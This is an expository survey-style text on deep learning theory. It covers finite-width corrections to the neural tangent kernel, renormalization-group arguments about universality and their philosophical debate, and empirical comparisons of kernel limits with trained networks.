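Extra layers make the corrections larger. Take a ReLU network with $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, and choose the starting weights so that the average squared size of the signal stays the same from layer to layer. In any particular network, each layer multiplies the squared size by a random factor with an average of 1 and a variance of $5/n$. These factors are independent, so they compound. If $q$ is the squared size after the last hidden layer, then

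$$\frac{\text{average of } q^2}{(\text{average of } q)^2} = \left(1 + \frac{5}{n}\right)^L \approx e^{5L/n}.$$

This treats the input's squared size as fixed. In the infinite-width limit at a fixed depth, the result is 1 and all networks carry a signal of the same size.

| Depth | Width | Depth/width | Average of q² over squared average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 1.63 |
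| 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 100 | 100 | 1 | 131 |

The two networks with a ratio of 0.1 behave almost identically, though one has ten times as many neurons per layer. With a ratio of 1, a few networks with very large signals dominate the average, and in a typical network $q$ is only about 8% of its average. A width of 100 therefore approximates infinite width reasonably well in a shallow network but very poorly in one of depth 100.

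*The Principles of Deep Learning Theory*, by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin, treats a deep network as nearly Gaussian, with corrections controlled by the ratio of depth to width. It argues that the most useful networks have a ratio that is small but not zero. At zero the representations don't change during training, and at large ratios random variation between networks dominates. The book also shows that networks with skip connections can be much deeper before this variation dominates. GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives a ratio of 0.008, but because it has skip connections, we can't conclude from this ratio that it is within 1% of a kernel method.

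Calculating finite-width corrections by hand takes a lot of algebra. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2026), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, reduce this work with a method from particle physics. In quantum field theory, a Gaussian distribution describes particles that don't interact, and departures from it describe interactions. Similarly, a network is Gaussian in the infinite-width limit, and finite width adds interactions. To average a combination of neuron inputs and tangent kernels over random initializations, one draws a dot for each quantity, connects the dots in every way the rules allow, and translates each diagram into a formula. Each diagram is proportional to a definite power of $1/n$, so a first-order calculation needs only a limited set of them.

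Guillen and colleagues tested the results by sampling up to a million random networks at each width. In the fourth layer of a network with a smooth relative of the ReLU, the infinite-width kernels were visibly wrong for narrow networks, but with the first correction they agreed with the samples from a width of about 20. They also proved that for ReLU networks, the average tangent kernel of an input with itself has no finite-width corrections, although the kernel between two different inputs does.

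A width of 20 is impressively small, but this result concerns average kernels before training, and individual networks vary around the average. The expansion could also give a good formula for the initial kernel and still describe a network poorly after thousands of training steps, when its features may have changed a lot.

### When feature learning is a correction

In an expansion around the NTK limit, feature learning is a correction of order $1/n$. For the two-layer network, each neuron's contribution to the kernel changes by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ during training. The direction of the change depends on the neuron's random output weight, so most of the changes cancel when we average over $n$ neurons, and the kernel changes by about $1/n$. This is smaller than Lee and colleagues' bound of order $1/\sqrt{n}$.

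A two-layer network without the nonlinear function shows how well this works. Train it on a single example with input 1 and answer $y$, starting from an output of 0. The output and its tangent kernel are

$$f = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\sum_i a_i w_i, \qquad \Theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \left(a_i^2 + w_i^2\right).$$

Under gradient flow, with the learning rate set to 1, they obey

$$\frac{df}{dt} = (y - f)\,\Theta, \qquad \frac{d\Theta}{dt} = \frac{4}{n}\, f\,(y - f).$$

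Dividing one equation by the other shows that $\Theta^2 - 4f^2/n$ never changes. With standard Gaussian weights, a wide network starts with $\Theta$ close to 2, so by the end of training the kernel has grown by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{y^2}{n}} = 1 + \frac{y^2}{2n} - \frac{y^4}{8n^2} + \dots$$

The kernel limit keeps only the 1, and the later terms are the finite-width corrections. At a width of 1,000 they behave as follows.

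| Answer y | Exact growth of the kernel | First correction included | Second correction included |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0005 | 1.0005 | 1.0005 |
| 10 | 1.049 | 1.050 | 1.049 |
| 32 | 1.42 | 1.51 | 1.38 |
| 100 | 3.32 | 6.00 | −6.50 |

The expansion is very accurate when the network has to learn a small output but fails when the output is large. The predicted kernel of −6.5 is impossible, since $\Theta$ is a sum of squares. Adding more terms makes the last row worse, because the series converges only if $y^2$ is at most $n$. The width is 1,000 in every row, so $1/n$ alone doesn't determine whether the expansion will work.

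Training this network to output $\sqrt{n}$ is equivalent to giving it an output factor of $1/n$, the mean-field scaling, and training it to output 1. With $y = \sqrt{n}$, $y^2/n$ equals 1 at every width, so the kernel always grows by 41% and widening the network doesn't bring it closer to the kernel limit.

If real networks change their features this much, the NTK limit is a poor place to start, even with corrections. The alternative is to start from the mean-field limit, which already includes feature learning, and correct for finite width. Bordelon and Pehlevan did this in 2023, in one of several studies of finite-size corrections that Simon and colleagues list. They found that feature learning in two-layer networks can reduce the variation between networks trained from different random starts. However, the mean-field equations are harder to solve.

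Yarotsky and colleagues expand the loss in powers of training time instead of $1/n$, so they don't have to choose a starting point in advance. For their array-learning model, each coefficient is a polynomial in the size of the array, the size of the model and the variance of the initial weights, and they use diagrams to track its terms. Which terms are largest depends on how these three quantities scale together, so a single expansion covers both the kernel and the mean-field regimes. In some cases they summed the whole series to get the loss throughout training, and the results agreed closely with experiments. They expect the method to extend to networks with polynomial activation functions, but ReLU networks are not polynomial in their weights.

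## Checking whether the omitted details matter

An idealized limit leaves out more than finite size. The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of spins, without the electrons, impurities and vibrations of a real one, and nobody could add all of these back one at a time. Yet the model gives the right critical exponents for some real magnets, and for fluids too. A model this unrealistic can still explain a result if the details it omits don't affect that result. Physicists check this with the renormalization group, which separates the details that affect large-scale behaviour from those that don't.

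### Averaging over blocks of spins

Let $K$ be the coupling strength between neighbouring spins divided by the temperature (in energy units), so that a hot magnet has a small $K$. Kadanoff's version of the method divides the grid into blocks, say two spins by two, and replaces each block with a single spin that points the way most of the block's spins do. It then shrinks the new grid until its spins are as close together as the old ones were. Neighbouring blocks also influence each other, so the next step is to find the coupling $K'$ that gives the new grid the same large-scale behaviour as the old one. The method then repeats these steps on the new grid.

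An exact calculation is difficult because, as Butterfield and Bouatta explain, each step generally creates new kinds of coupling, for example between spins that are further apart. A crude approximation by Migdal and Kadanoff keeps only one coupling. On a square grid, it merges the bonds in pairs, which doubles their strength to $2K$, and then sums over the two directions of the spin in the middle of each link. That sum is $e^{4K} + e^{-4K}$ if the two outer spins agree and 2 if they disagree. The new coupling has to reproduce the ratio of these numbers, so

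$$e^{2K'} = \cosh 4K.$$

Two magnets that start with almost the same coupling end up very different.

| Steps | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly hotter magnet | 0.300 | 0.292 | 0.269 | 0.211 | 0.096 |
| Slightly cooler magnet | 0.310 | 0.320 | 0.348 | 0.437 | 0.745 |

Distant blocks become independent of each other in the hotter magnet and align in the cooler one. The critical point lies between the two, at the fixed point $K^* = 0.305$, where coarse-graining leaves the coupling unchanged and the magnet looks the same at every scale.

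Near the fixed point, each step multiplies the distance from it by 1.68. Each step also halves the correlation length, measured in grid spacings. If the correlation length grows as $|K - K^*|^{-\nu}$, then $1.68^\nu = 2$, which gives $\nu = 1.34$. Onsager's exact solution has $K^* = 0.441$ and $\nu = 1$, so the approximation is poor. But it does show that the exponent comes from how fast the couplings move away from the fixed point, not from the magnet's starting coupling.

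When there are many couplings, each independent departure from the fixed point is multiplied by $2^y$ every time the scale doubles, where $y$ depends on the departure. Physicists call a departure relevant if $y$ is positive and irrelevant if $y$ is negative. For the three-dimensional Ising model, $y$ is about 1.59 for temperature and 2.48 for a magnetic field. Among the irrelevant departures that are unchanged when every spin is flipped, the one that shrinks most slowly has $y \approx -0.83$. Over ten doublings, a small error in the temperature grows by a factor of about 60,000, while this irrelevant departure shrinks by a factor of about 300.

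### Why fluids behave like magnets

A fluid also has a critical point, where its liquid and vapour become indistinguishable. Just below it, the difference between their densities varies as $(T_c - T)^\beta$ with $\beta \approx 0.326$. The magnetization of a magnet with one preferred axis vanishes with the same exponent. If we divide space into small cells that are either full or empty, the fluid resembles a grid of up and down spins. The couplings are quite different, but the differences are irrelevant, so both systems approach the same fixed point as the scale grows. Physicists call this universality and say that the two systems belong to the same universality class.

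*Universality* (2021), an online essay, credits Robert Griffiths with first stating the idea in 1970. It quotes Kadanoff's later summary, in which the classes depend on the system's dimension, the symmetry of the order parameter (the quantity, such as magnetization, that distinguishes the phases), and "perhaps other criteria". A magnet whose spins can point in any direction has $\nu \approx 0.71$, while the Ising model and fluids have $\nu \approx 0.63$, because their order parameters have different symmetries.

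Only some properties are universal. In units of the coupling strength, the two-dimensional Ising model's critical temperature is 2.27 on a square grid and 1.52 on a hexagonal one, but the critical exponent $\nu$ is 1 on both. So it makes little sense to claim that a detail such as the grid's shape doesn't matter without specifying which property it doesn't affect.

Whether an omitted detail appears to matter also depends on the range of scales examined. Butterfield and Bouatta describe thin films that behave like three-dimensional systems as they approach their critical temperature, then switch to two-dimensional behaviour once the correlation length becomes comparable with the film's thickness. An experimenter who stopped before the switch would have concluded that the thickness made no difference.

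### Minimal models and Lange's objections

Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, built a general account of explanation on this kind of argument. They think that a minimal model, one that caricatures the real system, explains because we can show that the details distinguishing it from real systems are irrelevant. They reject the usual view among philosophers that a model explains because it shares the important features of the real system, such as its causes.

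Their main example is the lattice gas, a computer model in which particles hop between the points of a hexagonal grid and collide according to simple rules. Averaged over many points, its flow through a pipe has the same parabolic profile as a real liquid's, fastest in the middle and slowest at the walls. A renormalization argument traces this to three features the lattice gas shares with real fluids: local interactions, conservation laws and symmetry. A lattice gas on a square grid lacks the required symmetry and doesn't reproduce fluid flow properly, because its flow depends on the direction of the grid lines even at large scales.

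Marc Lange objected in 2015 that belonging to the same universality class is a symmetrical relation. If it lets the lattice gas explain water, it should also let water explain the lattice gas, and scientists never offer explanations like that. He added that being in the same class is itself a common feature, so the account seems to reduce to the view it opposes. He also denied that an explanation has to answer every question it raises. For example, a symmetry can explain how a fluid flows even if nobody knows why the symmetry holds.

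*Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations* defends Batterman and Rice by replying that they want to explain a pattern found in many different systems, so neither the lattice gas nor water has to explain the other. Unless someone can say why the remaining details don't matter, the agreement between the lattice gas and water might be a coincidence.

The reply about symmetry seems right. But Lange also seems right that common features explain the behavior, since conservation and locality are features of water that help produce its flow. The demonstration adds a reason to believe that the other features don't matter. Anyone who wants to rely on a limit needs that reason, whether or not it counts as part of the explanation. *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors* emphasizes justification, arguing that scientists can justifiably use an idealized model to explain a real system when both are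 in the same universality class.

### Whether renormalization needs an infinite system

Batterman thinks the renormalization group needs an infinite system, but Norton disagrees. Norton argues that each step replaces $N$ spins with a smaller number, which only makes sense if $N$ is finite. Each step must also leave the sum over states $Z$ unchanged. In an infinite system, $Z$ is zero or infinite, so this requirement wouldn't determine the new coupling. On this view, the critical exponents are limit properties, like the area-to-volume ratio of the growing spheres.

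A finite grid eventually runs out of spins. One with 1,024 spins along each side shrinks to a single spin after ten steps, so irrelevant details fade without vanishing completely. With $y = -0.83$, a departure shrinks to 8% of its starting size in a cube with 20 spins along each side, and to less than a millionth in a block of 10²³ atoms. Norton's point therefore helps people who study networks, because they can ask how much a detail fades by the time a network reaches a realistic size, and answer without an infinite network.

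### Where networks have a mechanism

The closest counterpart for networks concerns random starting weights. The central limit theorem is a kind of renormalization argument. Adding independent random terms with the same distribution and an average of zero in pairs, then dividing each sum by $\sqrt{2}$, keeps the variance the same but halves the excess kurtosis, which measures how far the fourth moment departs from its Gaussian value. After many such steps, only the variance of the original terms still affects the distribution of the sums.

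Suppose the two-layer network introduced at the start has output weights of +1 or −1, chosen by coin flips, instead of Gaussian ones. The ratio is then $3 + 3/n$ instead of $3 + 15/n$. At a width of 10, the ratio is 4.5 with Gaussian weights and 3.3 with coin-flip weights, but at a width of 1,000 the ratios are 3.015 and 3.003. The choice of weight distribution matters less as the network widens because it affects only the $1/n$ term.

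Random matrix theory has similar results. The eigenvalues follow the same Marchenko–Pastur distribution whether the inputs are Gaussian or coin flips. But some structure in the data still affects the spectrum in the limit. Suppose there are half as many input dimensions as data points, and the inputs have variance 4 in one direction and 1 in all the others. As the problem grows, one eigenvalue converges to about 4.67, while the rest of the spectrum keeps the same edges.

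Huang and Deng describe something similar in trained networks. The matrix of second derivatives of the loss has a broad bulk of small eigenvalues, which resembles random-matrix predictions, and a few large outliers that reflect structure. They also cite evidence that training moves the weights mainly along the outlier directions, so the universal bulk may matter less for learning than the outliers do.

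### Loss curves that coincide

Other regularities come from experiments, such as the finding that under μP the best learning rate for a narrow network also suits a much wider one. But *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Vyas and co-authors, who found that networks of different widths start out alike and then gradually diverge over training.

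Qiu and colleagues got closer agreement by training larger models for longer. They trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict the next piece of an image or the next move in a chess game. The models had between about 10 and 80 million parameters. For each size, they estimated how much training data would make the best use of computation. In the chess task this amount grew as the 1.02 power of the number of parameters, so a model eight times larger saw about 8.3 times as much data. They subtracted from each model's loss an estimate of the part that no amount of scaling would remove, divided the remainder by its value at the end of the run, and plotted the result against the fraction of training completed.

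The curves for different model sizes nearly coincided. When the learning rate decayed to zero, they differed from one another by less than the random variation between runs of a single model, in some cases for the whole second half of training. Dividing by the final value forces all the curves to meet at the end, so some agreement there is automatic. But the curves separated under two changes that should break the collapse. In one experiment, Qiu and colleagues raised the exponent from 1.02 to 1.2, so that a model eight times larger trained on about 12 times as much data. In another, on seven-layer networks with widths from 384 to 2,048, they replaced μP with one learning rate for every width, and the curves separated even for small networks whose final losses were almost identical. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar collapse for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise.

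Qiu and colleagues can partly explain the collapse. With a constant learning rate, the average loss after $t$ tokens (pieces of data) for a model with $p$ parameters roughly follows

$$L = L_0 + t^{-a} + p^{-b},$$

in suitable units. The computation used is proportional to $tp$. Minimizing the loss at a fixed amount of computation gives $a\,t^{-a} = b\,p^{-b}$, so the two sources of error stay in a fixed ratio $r = b/a$ as the model grows. After a fraction $x$ of training, the rescaled loss is then

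$$\frac{r\,x^{-a} + 1}{r + 1},$$

and the model size has cancelled out. If $a = b = 0.5$, for example, the rescaled loss halfway through training is 1.21 for every size. Qiu and colleagues also built a simple model of the random noise in training, which accounts for the tighter agreement when the learning rate decays.

This derivation starts from power laws that nobody has yet fully explained. The universality it gives is also weaker than the kind that links fluids and magnets, because the curve depends on the learning-rate schedule and on $a$ and $b$, which can differ between tasks. The collapse relates different sizes of one kind of network and doesn't show that different kinds are alike. Even for one kind, an eightfold range of sizes is too narrow to rule out a change in behavior like the one that happens in thin films.

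### Similar representations in different models

Finding that different kinds of models end up alike would be better evidence of universality. In 2024, Huh and co-authors found that as language models improve, their hidden representations become more similar to those of vision models. They proposed that capable models are converging on a shared representation of the world, and called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis.

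*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this trend comes from how researchers measure similarity. One common score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), compares the similarities that two networks assign to every pair of inputs. A perfect match scores 1, but unrelated networks still score above 0. With 1,000 inputs and independent Gaussian features, CKA is about 0.09 for two networks with 100 features each, 0.5 with 1,000 features, and 0.8 with 4,000. Wider models therefore get higher scores even if their features are unrelated.

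Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. With two 12-layer models, there are 144 chances for a lucky match, and with two 48-layer models there are 2,304. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by shuffling one model's inputs, so that they no longer corresponded to the other's, and repeating the whole search. They counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. After this correction, the trend in the global scores largely disappeared. Inputs still had similar nearest neighbours across models, but the distances between those neighbours did not match.

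*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) replied that this comparison changes two things at once. The nearest-neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while scores like CKA are global and depend on numerical similarities. The paper therefore introduced a global score that ignores exact distances. For each model, it links all the inputs into a tree with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links the two models' trees share. After the same correction, agreement on this score also generally rose with model capacity. When the lengths of the shared links had to match as well, agreement fell and the trend flattened, and the same happened with nearest neighbours.

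How much that result shows depends on how strict the requirement is. At their most tolerant setting, a link whose lengths differ by 10% still counts as 0.91 of a match. At the middle setting, it counts as less than a thousandth, and even a link whose lengths differ by 1% counts as only 0.37. The strictest setting is a hundred times stricter than that, and it would be surprising if independently trained models passed it. The safest conclusion is that models increasingly agree on which inputs are related, but agree much less on exact distances. Magnets are similar in that their exponents are universal but their critical temperatures are not. For magnets, though, physicists can calculate which properties to expect in common.

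### Looking for a mechanism

Researchers have mostly observed that details don't matter in trained networks, without being able to show why. Simon and colleagues list several attempts to explain it. In a wide network with fixed random features, the similarity between two inputs is an average over neurons, so by the law of large numbers any two such networks nearly agree on it. At a width of 1,000, they typically differ by a few percent. This explains the agreement, but only for features that training doesn't change. In deep linear networks, theorists can prove that the randomness of training pushes different networks towards similar representations. Other results show that representations converge if training finds the best possible solution and the data come from a suitable kind of process.

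Zhang and co-authors found that diffusion models with quite different architectures produce nearly identical images from the same starting noise. Simon and colleagues cite later work that accurately predicts the behaviour of such networks by assuming that they favour local structure and adapt to the geometry of images. This later work is closer to the lattice gas example, because it identifies features the networks share and derives consequences from them.

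All of these attempts have trouble accounting for the structure of the data. Simon and colleagues suggest that different models may learn similar representations because the world's data have similar structure, such as the power laws in image statistics and word frequencies. If so, that structure still matters in the limit.

In the kernel limit, for example, suppose that the network's $k$-th error pattern has eigenvalue $1/k^2$ and contributes $1/k^s$ to the starting loss. By time $t$, training has removed most of the patterns with $k$ below about $\sqrt{t}$, leaving a loss proportional to $t^{-(s-1)/2}$. Training a hundred times longer therefore reduces the loss tenfold if $s = 2$ and a hundredfold if $s = 3$. More width can't remove this difference because the network is already infinitely wide, and the ratio between the two losses grows with longer training. In renormalization-group terms,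 $s$ behaves like a relevant detail.

One possible answer is that numbers like $s$ play the role that dimension and symmetry play for magnets: they sort tasks into classes within which all other details are irrelevant. To support this, theorists would have to identify which statistics of images or text define a class, then show that two data sets that share those statistics but otherwise differ give learning curves that get closer as networks and the amount of data grow. Nobody has done this for realistic data, and Simon and colleagues say that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents of real learning curves from the data and the architecture.

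## Testing the neural tangent kernel against trained networks

In 2018, Arthur Jacot and two co-authors showed that very wide networks train like a kernel method. In 2026, Jacot co-wrote a survey that concluded this limit was the wrong one to study. Between those dates, researchers repeatedly compared the limit's predictions with trained networks. They tested several different claims, some of which have held up.

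### Why the theorem raised hopes

With a single fixed kernel, Jacot and colleagues seemed to have explained both why training succeeds and why networks generalize. In the infinite-width limit, the kernel guaranteed convergence for losses that are convex in the network's outputs and determined the predictions on new inputs.

"Neural Tangent Kernel: Convergence and Generalization in Neural Networks" tested whether finite networks approach the infinite-width limit. In ReLU networks with four layers of weights, the kernel grew over 200 training steps at a width of 500 but hardly changed at 10,000. In another experiment, networks were trained on four points of a circle from ten random initializations. Even at a width of 50, the spread of the trained functions was close to the predicted Gaussian distribution.

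A third test used 512 handwritten digits from the MNIST data set and an artificial target, made by adding a small multiple of one kernel eigenvector to the network's starting function. In the infinite-width limit, the network should move towards such a target in a straight line. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones stayed closer to the line. The narrower ones unexpectedly converged faster, perhaps because their kernels grew, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate.

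These were sensible tests of a limit theorem, since they varied the width and looked for a trend. But none of the networks was trained to recognize digits, so the tests didn't show whether the networks people use are near the limit.

### Networks that follow their linearization

In 2019, Lee and colleagues tested a more ambitious claim, that networks of practical size follow their linearized versions throughout training. They used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. One network, with five hidden layers of 2,048 neurons, learned to tell horses from planes using 256 of the 50,000 training images. The kernel computed before training predicted the network's outputs, loss and even individual weights very well.

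Lee and colleagues then trained a wide residual network (an image network with skip connections) with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 photographs. They used small batches and momentum, as is common in practice. The network's linearized version again gave very similar outputs and accuracy. They suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in the kernel regime.

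The kernel computed from a network's actual starting weights predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did. In a network of width $n$, random starting weights put the kernel about $1/\sqrt{n}$ away from its limit, while training moves it by only about $1/n$. At a width of 2,048, these differences are about 2% and 0.05%, ignoring constants. The linearized network uses the kernel from the starting weights, so its agreement with the trained network is weaker evidence about infinite width than it first appears.

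The results had other limitations. The gap between a network and its linearization grew with the number of training examples, although more width could compensate, and the learning rates were small enough for training to be nearly continuous. So the experiments showed that a practical architecture can train in the kernel regime, but not that people normally train it that way or that it would perform as well if they did.

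### Exact kernels for image networks

Measuring how well infinitely wide networks perform requires computing their kernels. *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave an efficient way to do this for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Earlier work had approximated these kernels with randomly initialized finite networks, which made them noticeably less accurate.

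They compared each kernel with a 1,024-channel network of the same architecture on CIFAR-10. For a fair comparison, they trained the networks without common aids such as weight decay or altered copies of the training images. Some architectures use pooling, which averages each feature over all positions before the last layer. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly; random guessing would get 10%.

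| Layers | Network, no pooling | Kernel, no pooling | Network, pooling | Kernel, pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60.0 | 64.5 | 63.8 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 60.2 | 65.5 | 80.9 | 75.9 |
| 6 | 64.1 | 66.0 | 83.8 | 76.7 |
| 11 | 69.5 | 65.9 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| 21 | 75.6 | 64.1 | 83.3 | 77.1 |

The best kernel was about ten points more accurate than any earlier method with a fixed kernel, but about six points less accurate than the best network. Arora and colleagues concluded that finite width has benefits, and that theories confined to the kernel regime probably cannot fully explain the success of neural networks.

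The effect of depth seems more informative than the six-point gap. Without pooling, going from 3 to 21 layers raised the network's accuracy by almost 16 points but barely changed the kernel's, so the kernels do not capture what these networks gain from depth.

### Lazy training without width

An objection to the whole approach had already appeared in December 2018. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, argued that the kernel regime comes from the scale of a model's output and has little to do with having many neurons. For the squared loss, they showed that a model stays close to its linearization if

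$$\kappa = \|f_0 - y\|\,\frac{\|D^2 f\|}{\|Df\|^2}$$

is small. Here $f_0 - y$ is the starting error, and $Df$ and $D^2f$ are the first and second derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the starting output is zero, multiplying the model by $\alpha$ divides $\kappa$ by $\alpha$.

Even a model with one weight can be lazy, meaning that its tangent kernel barely changes during training. Suppose the model $f = \alpha(w^2 - 1)$ starts at $w = 1$ and is trained to output 1. It fits this target exactly when it reaches $w = \sqrt{1 + 1/\alpha}$. When $\alpha = 1$, the weight grows by 41% and the kernel doubles, but when $\alpha = 100$, the weight grows by only 0.5% and the kernel by 1%.

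This weakened the case for inferring from a large network's width that it must be close to the kernel regime. A wide network need not be lazy, as the mean-field limit also shows, and the model here is lazy even though it has no width.

An expanded version in 2019 added experiments on CIFAR-10. Chizat and colleagues took VGG-11, a widely used convolutional network, and multiplied its output by factors from 1 to 10,000,000. As the factor increased, accuracy dropped and then levelled off. More neurons also stayed active on the same inputs as before training, a sign of linear behaviour. This is a strong design because it varies the laziness while keeping the architecture and data the same.

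They also widened two networks and trained each in both ways.

| Network | Normal training, test accuracy | Linearized, test accuracy | Linearized, training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 times as wide | 89.7% | 61.7% | 61.0% |
| ResNet, 7 times as wide | 91.0% | 56.7% | 55.0% |

The gaps of 28 and 34 points are hard to interpret because, as the last column shows, the linear models got about 40% of the training images wrong. A linear model with this many parameters should be able to fit its training data. Chizat and colleagues attributed the failure to poor conditioning, meaning that some error patterns have such small eigenvalues that gradient descent barely reduces them in any reasonable time. Part of the gap therefore comes from unfinished training rather than bad features. Arora and colleagues avoided this problem by solving directly for the fully trained model, and their gap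 of about six points is probably a better guide to how much accuracy is lost by keeping the features fixed.

Lee and colleagues' residual network matched its linearization while this one fell far behind, but the two results are compatible. Chizat and colleagues claimed that the networks that perform well are far from the lazy regime, and did not deny that wide networks can be lazy.

### A task that defeats every fixed kernel

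One could blame an accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 on a poor choice of kernel. A proof can cover all kernels at once.

Suppose each input is a list of 100 coin flips, written as +1 or −1, and the correct answer is the product of two particular flips. There are 4,950 possible pairs, each defining a different task, and the products for different pairs are uncorrelated. A kernel method with $m$ training examples predicts with a weighted sum of $m$ functions, $k(x, x_1), \dots, k(x, x_m)$, none of which depends on the answers. These functions span a space of at most $m$ dimensions, which can account for at most a fraction $m/4950$ of the variation in the answers, averaged over the 4,950 tasks.

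With 495 examples, then, any fixed kernel leaves at least 90% of the variation unexplained on average across the pairs. The tangent kernel of an infinitely wide, fully connected network treats all the flips alike, so for random training inputs the bound applies equally to every pair. There are $d(d-1)/2$ pairs among $d$ flips, so the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as $d^2$.

A tiny network can represent the answer exactly, because

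$$x_i x_j = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|x_i + x_j| - |x_i - x_j|\big),$$

and each absolute value takes two ReLU neurons. The data are not the obstacle either. Twenty examples rule out every wrong pair more than 99% of the time.

This doesn't prove that gradient descent will find the right four neurons. In 2019, Colin Wei and co-authors studied a similar task, in which the label depends on two of $d$ coordinates. They proved that the best two-layer network with a penalty on large weights needs a number of examples proportional to $d$, while the NTK needs at least on the order of $d^2$. Their result is about the best network, regardless of how training finds it. Simon and colleagues cite later proofs, from 2022 and 2023, that nonlinear networks beat kernel methods on structured tasks with Gaussian inputs because they learn the relevant features.

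These proofs show that networks are not always equivalent to kernel methods, but they don't establish how closely learning from photographs resembles a task designed to be hard for kernel methods.

### Finite against infinite networks

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, July 2020), a large study, complicated earlier findings. It started from networks trained under the conditions of the theorem, with small learning rates and no weight decay, then added the usual training techniques one at a time. Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10.

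The kernels outperformed finite fully connected networks with three layers of width 2,048, even after the researchers added large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping. Averaging the predictions of several networks with different random starts closed the gap. The finite networks had done worse mainly because of random variation between starts, so here the infinite-width limit was a good description of a network with that variation averaged out.

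Convolutional networks with eight layers, 512 channels and pooling beat their kernels, as Arora and colleagues had found. Averaging widened their lead and, since it removes noise, the networks must have had some advantage that their kernels lack.

Without pooling, the result depended on how the researchers trained the network. The kernel beat the basic version of the network, but weight decay combined with early stopping raised the network's accuracy by 10 to 15 points and put it ahead. Weight decay pulls weights towards zero, whereas the usual penalty in kernel regression corresponds to pulling them towards their starting values. Large learning rates also broke the correspondence between the network and the kernel. Weight decay and large learning rates are both standard practice, so the theorem's conditions exclude much of what people do to make networks work well.

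The same study also examined weight sharing. A convolutional network uses the same filters everywhere, so shifting an image shifts its hidden representation. Without pooling, this sharing provably has no effect on the predictions in the infinite-width limit. The researchers tested this by shifting and cropping images. A wide convolutional network lost accuracy as fast as a fully connected one, while a narrow convolutional network trained with weight decay lost it much more slowly. The limit therefore removes a benefit that engineers designed into these networks.

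With the best methods in the study, the kernel for training only the last layer did slightly better than the NTK, although one might expect it to do worse because the hidden layers never learn.

| Architecture | NTK (all layers trained) | Last layer only |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 61.5% | 62.4% |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 70.5% | 73.2% |
| Convolutional, pooling | 83.7% | 84.8% |

If training the hidden layers helps real image networks, the NTK does not seem to capture how.

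Accuracy alone could not settle the argument. Rescaling the images to reduce correlations between pixels brought the pooling kernel's accuracy within one or two points of the finite network's, and the researchers still believed that wide networks were the most promising direction for theory.

### A kernel that changes in the first few epochs

Two methods can reach similar accuracy for different reasons, so it also helps to watch the kernel itself. Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, did this for ResNet20, a residual network with 20 layers, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They measured the distance between the kernel matrices $K$ and $K'$ at two moments of training as

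$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{tr}(K K'^\top)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K K^\top)\,\mathrm{tr}(K' K'^\top)}}.$$

This measure is zero if one matrix is a multiple of the other, so it ignores the overall growth that Jacot and colleagues had noticed. The kernel changed very quickly in the first two or three epochs (passes through the training data), then kept changing at a slow, steady rate.

To find out whether the change mattered, they trained the network normally for a while, linearized it at its current weights, and continued training the linear model. Linearizing at the start gives the standard NTK method. Waiting three or four epochs cut the test error to a third or less of that method's. Waiting between 30 and 90 epochs gave about the same error as training normally for all 200 epochs. They stopped the linearized training wherever its test error was lowest, which favours the kernels, so the early gap is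 unlikely to be an artefact of overtraining them.

The theorem also assumes a small learning rate, so too large a rate might have explained the discrepancy. Fort and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the lowest rate that still let the network converge within 1,000 epochs. Normal training still outperformed linearized training in the first few epochs, so the learning rate did not fully explain the discrepancy.

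They also made two copies of a network, either at the start of training or a few epochs in, and trained each copy on the examples in a different random order. In a linearized network with a convex loss, the loss on a straight line between two solutions cannot rise above the loss at both ends. The error did rise along the line between the copies' final weights when they were split at the start, but hardly at all when they were split after a few epochs.

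Fort and colleagues concluded that a random kernel fixed at the start of training is a poor description of training in practice. But their experiment gave more support to linearization itself, because once a network has learned useful features, a linear model built on them can do the rest of the learning.

### How error falls with more data

All these comparisons used data sets of a fixed size, and methods with similar errors at one size can improve at very different rates as data is added. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, the 11-layer pooling kernel had an error of 48% with 2,000 training images and 23% with all 50,000. If the error followed a power of the number of images, the exponent would be about −0.23. A hypothetical network that also started at 48% but improved with an exponent of −0.35 would reach 16% with 50,000 images. With five million, the network's error would be 3% and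 the kernel's 8%, so the ratio of the kernel's error to the network's would rise from about 1.5 to 2.5.

In *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022), Vyas and co-authors measured how real networks and kernels improve with more data. They tested the matching infinite-width kernels, as well as the kernels of finite networks before training and after various amounts of it. The networks improved faster with data than any of these kernels.

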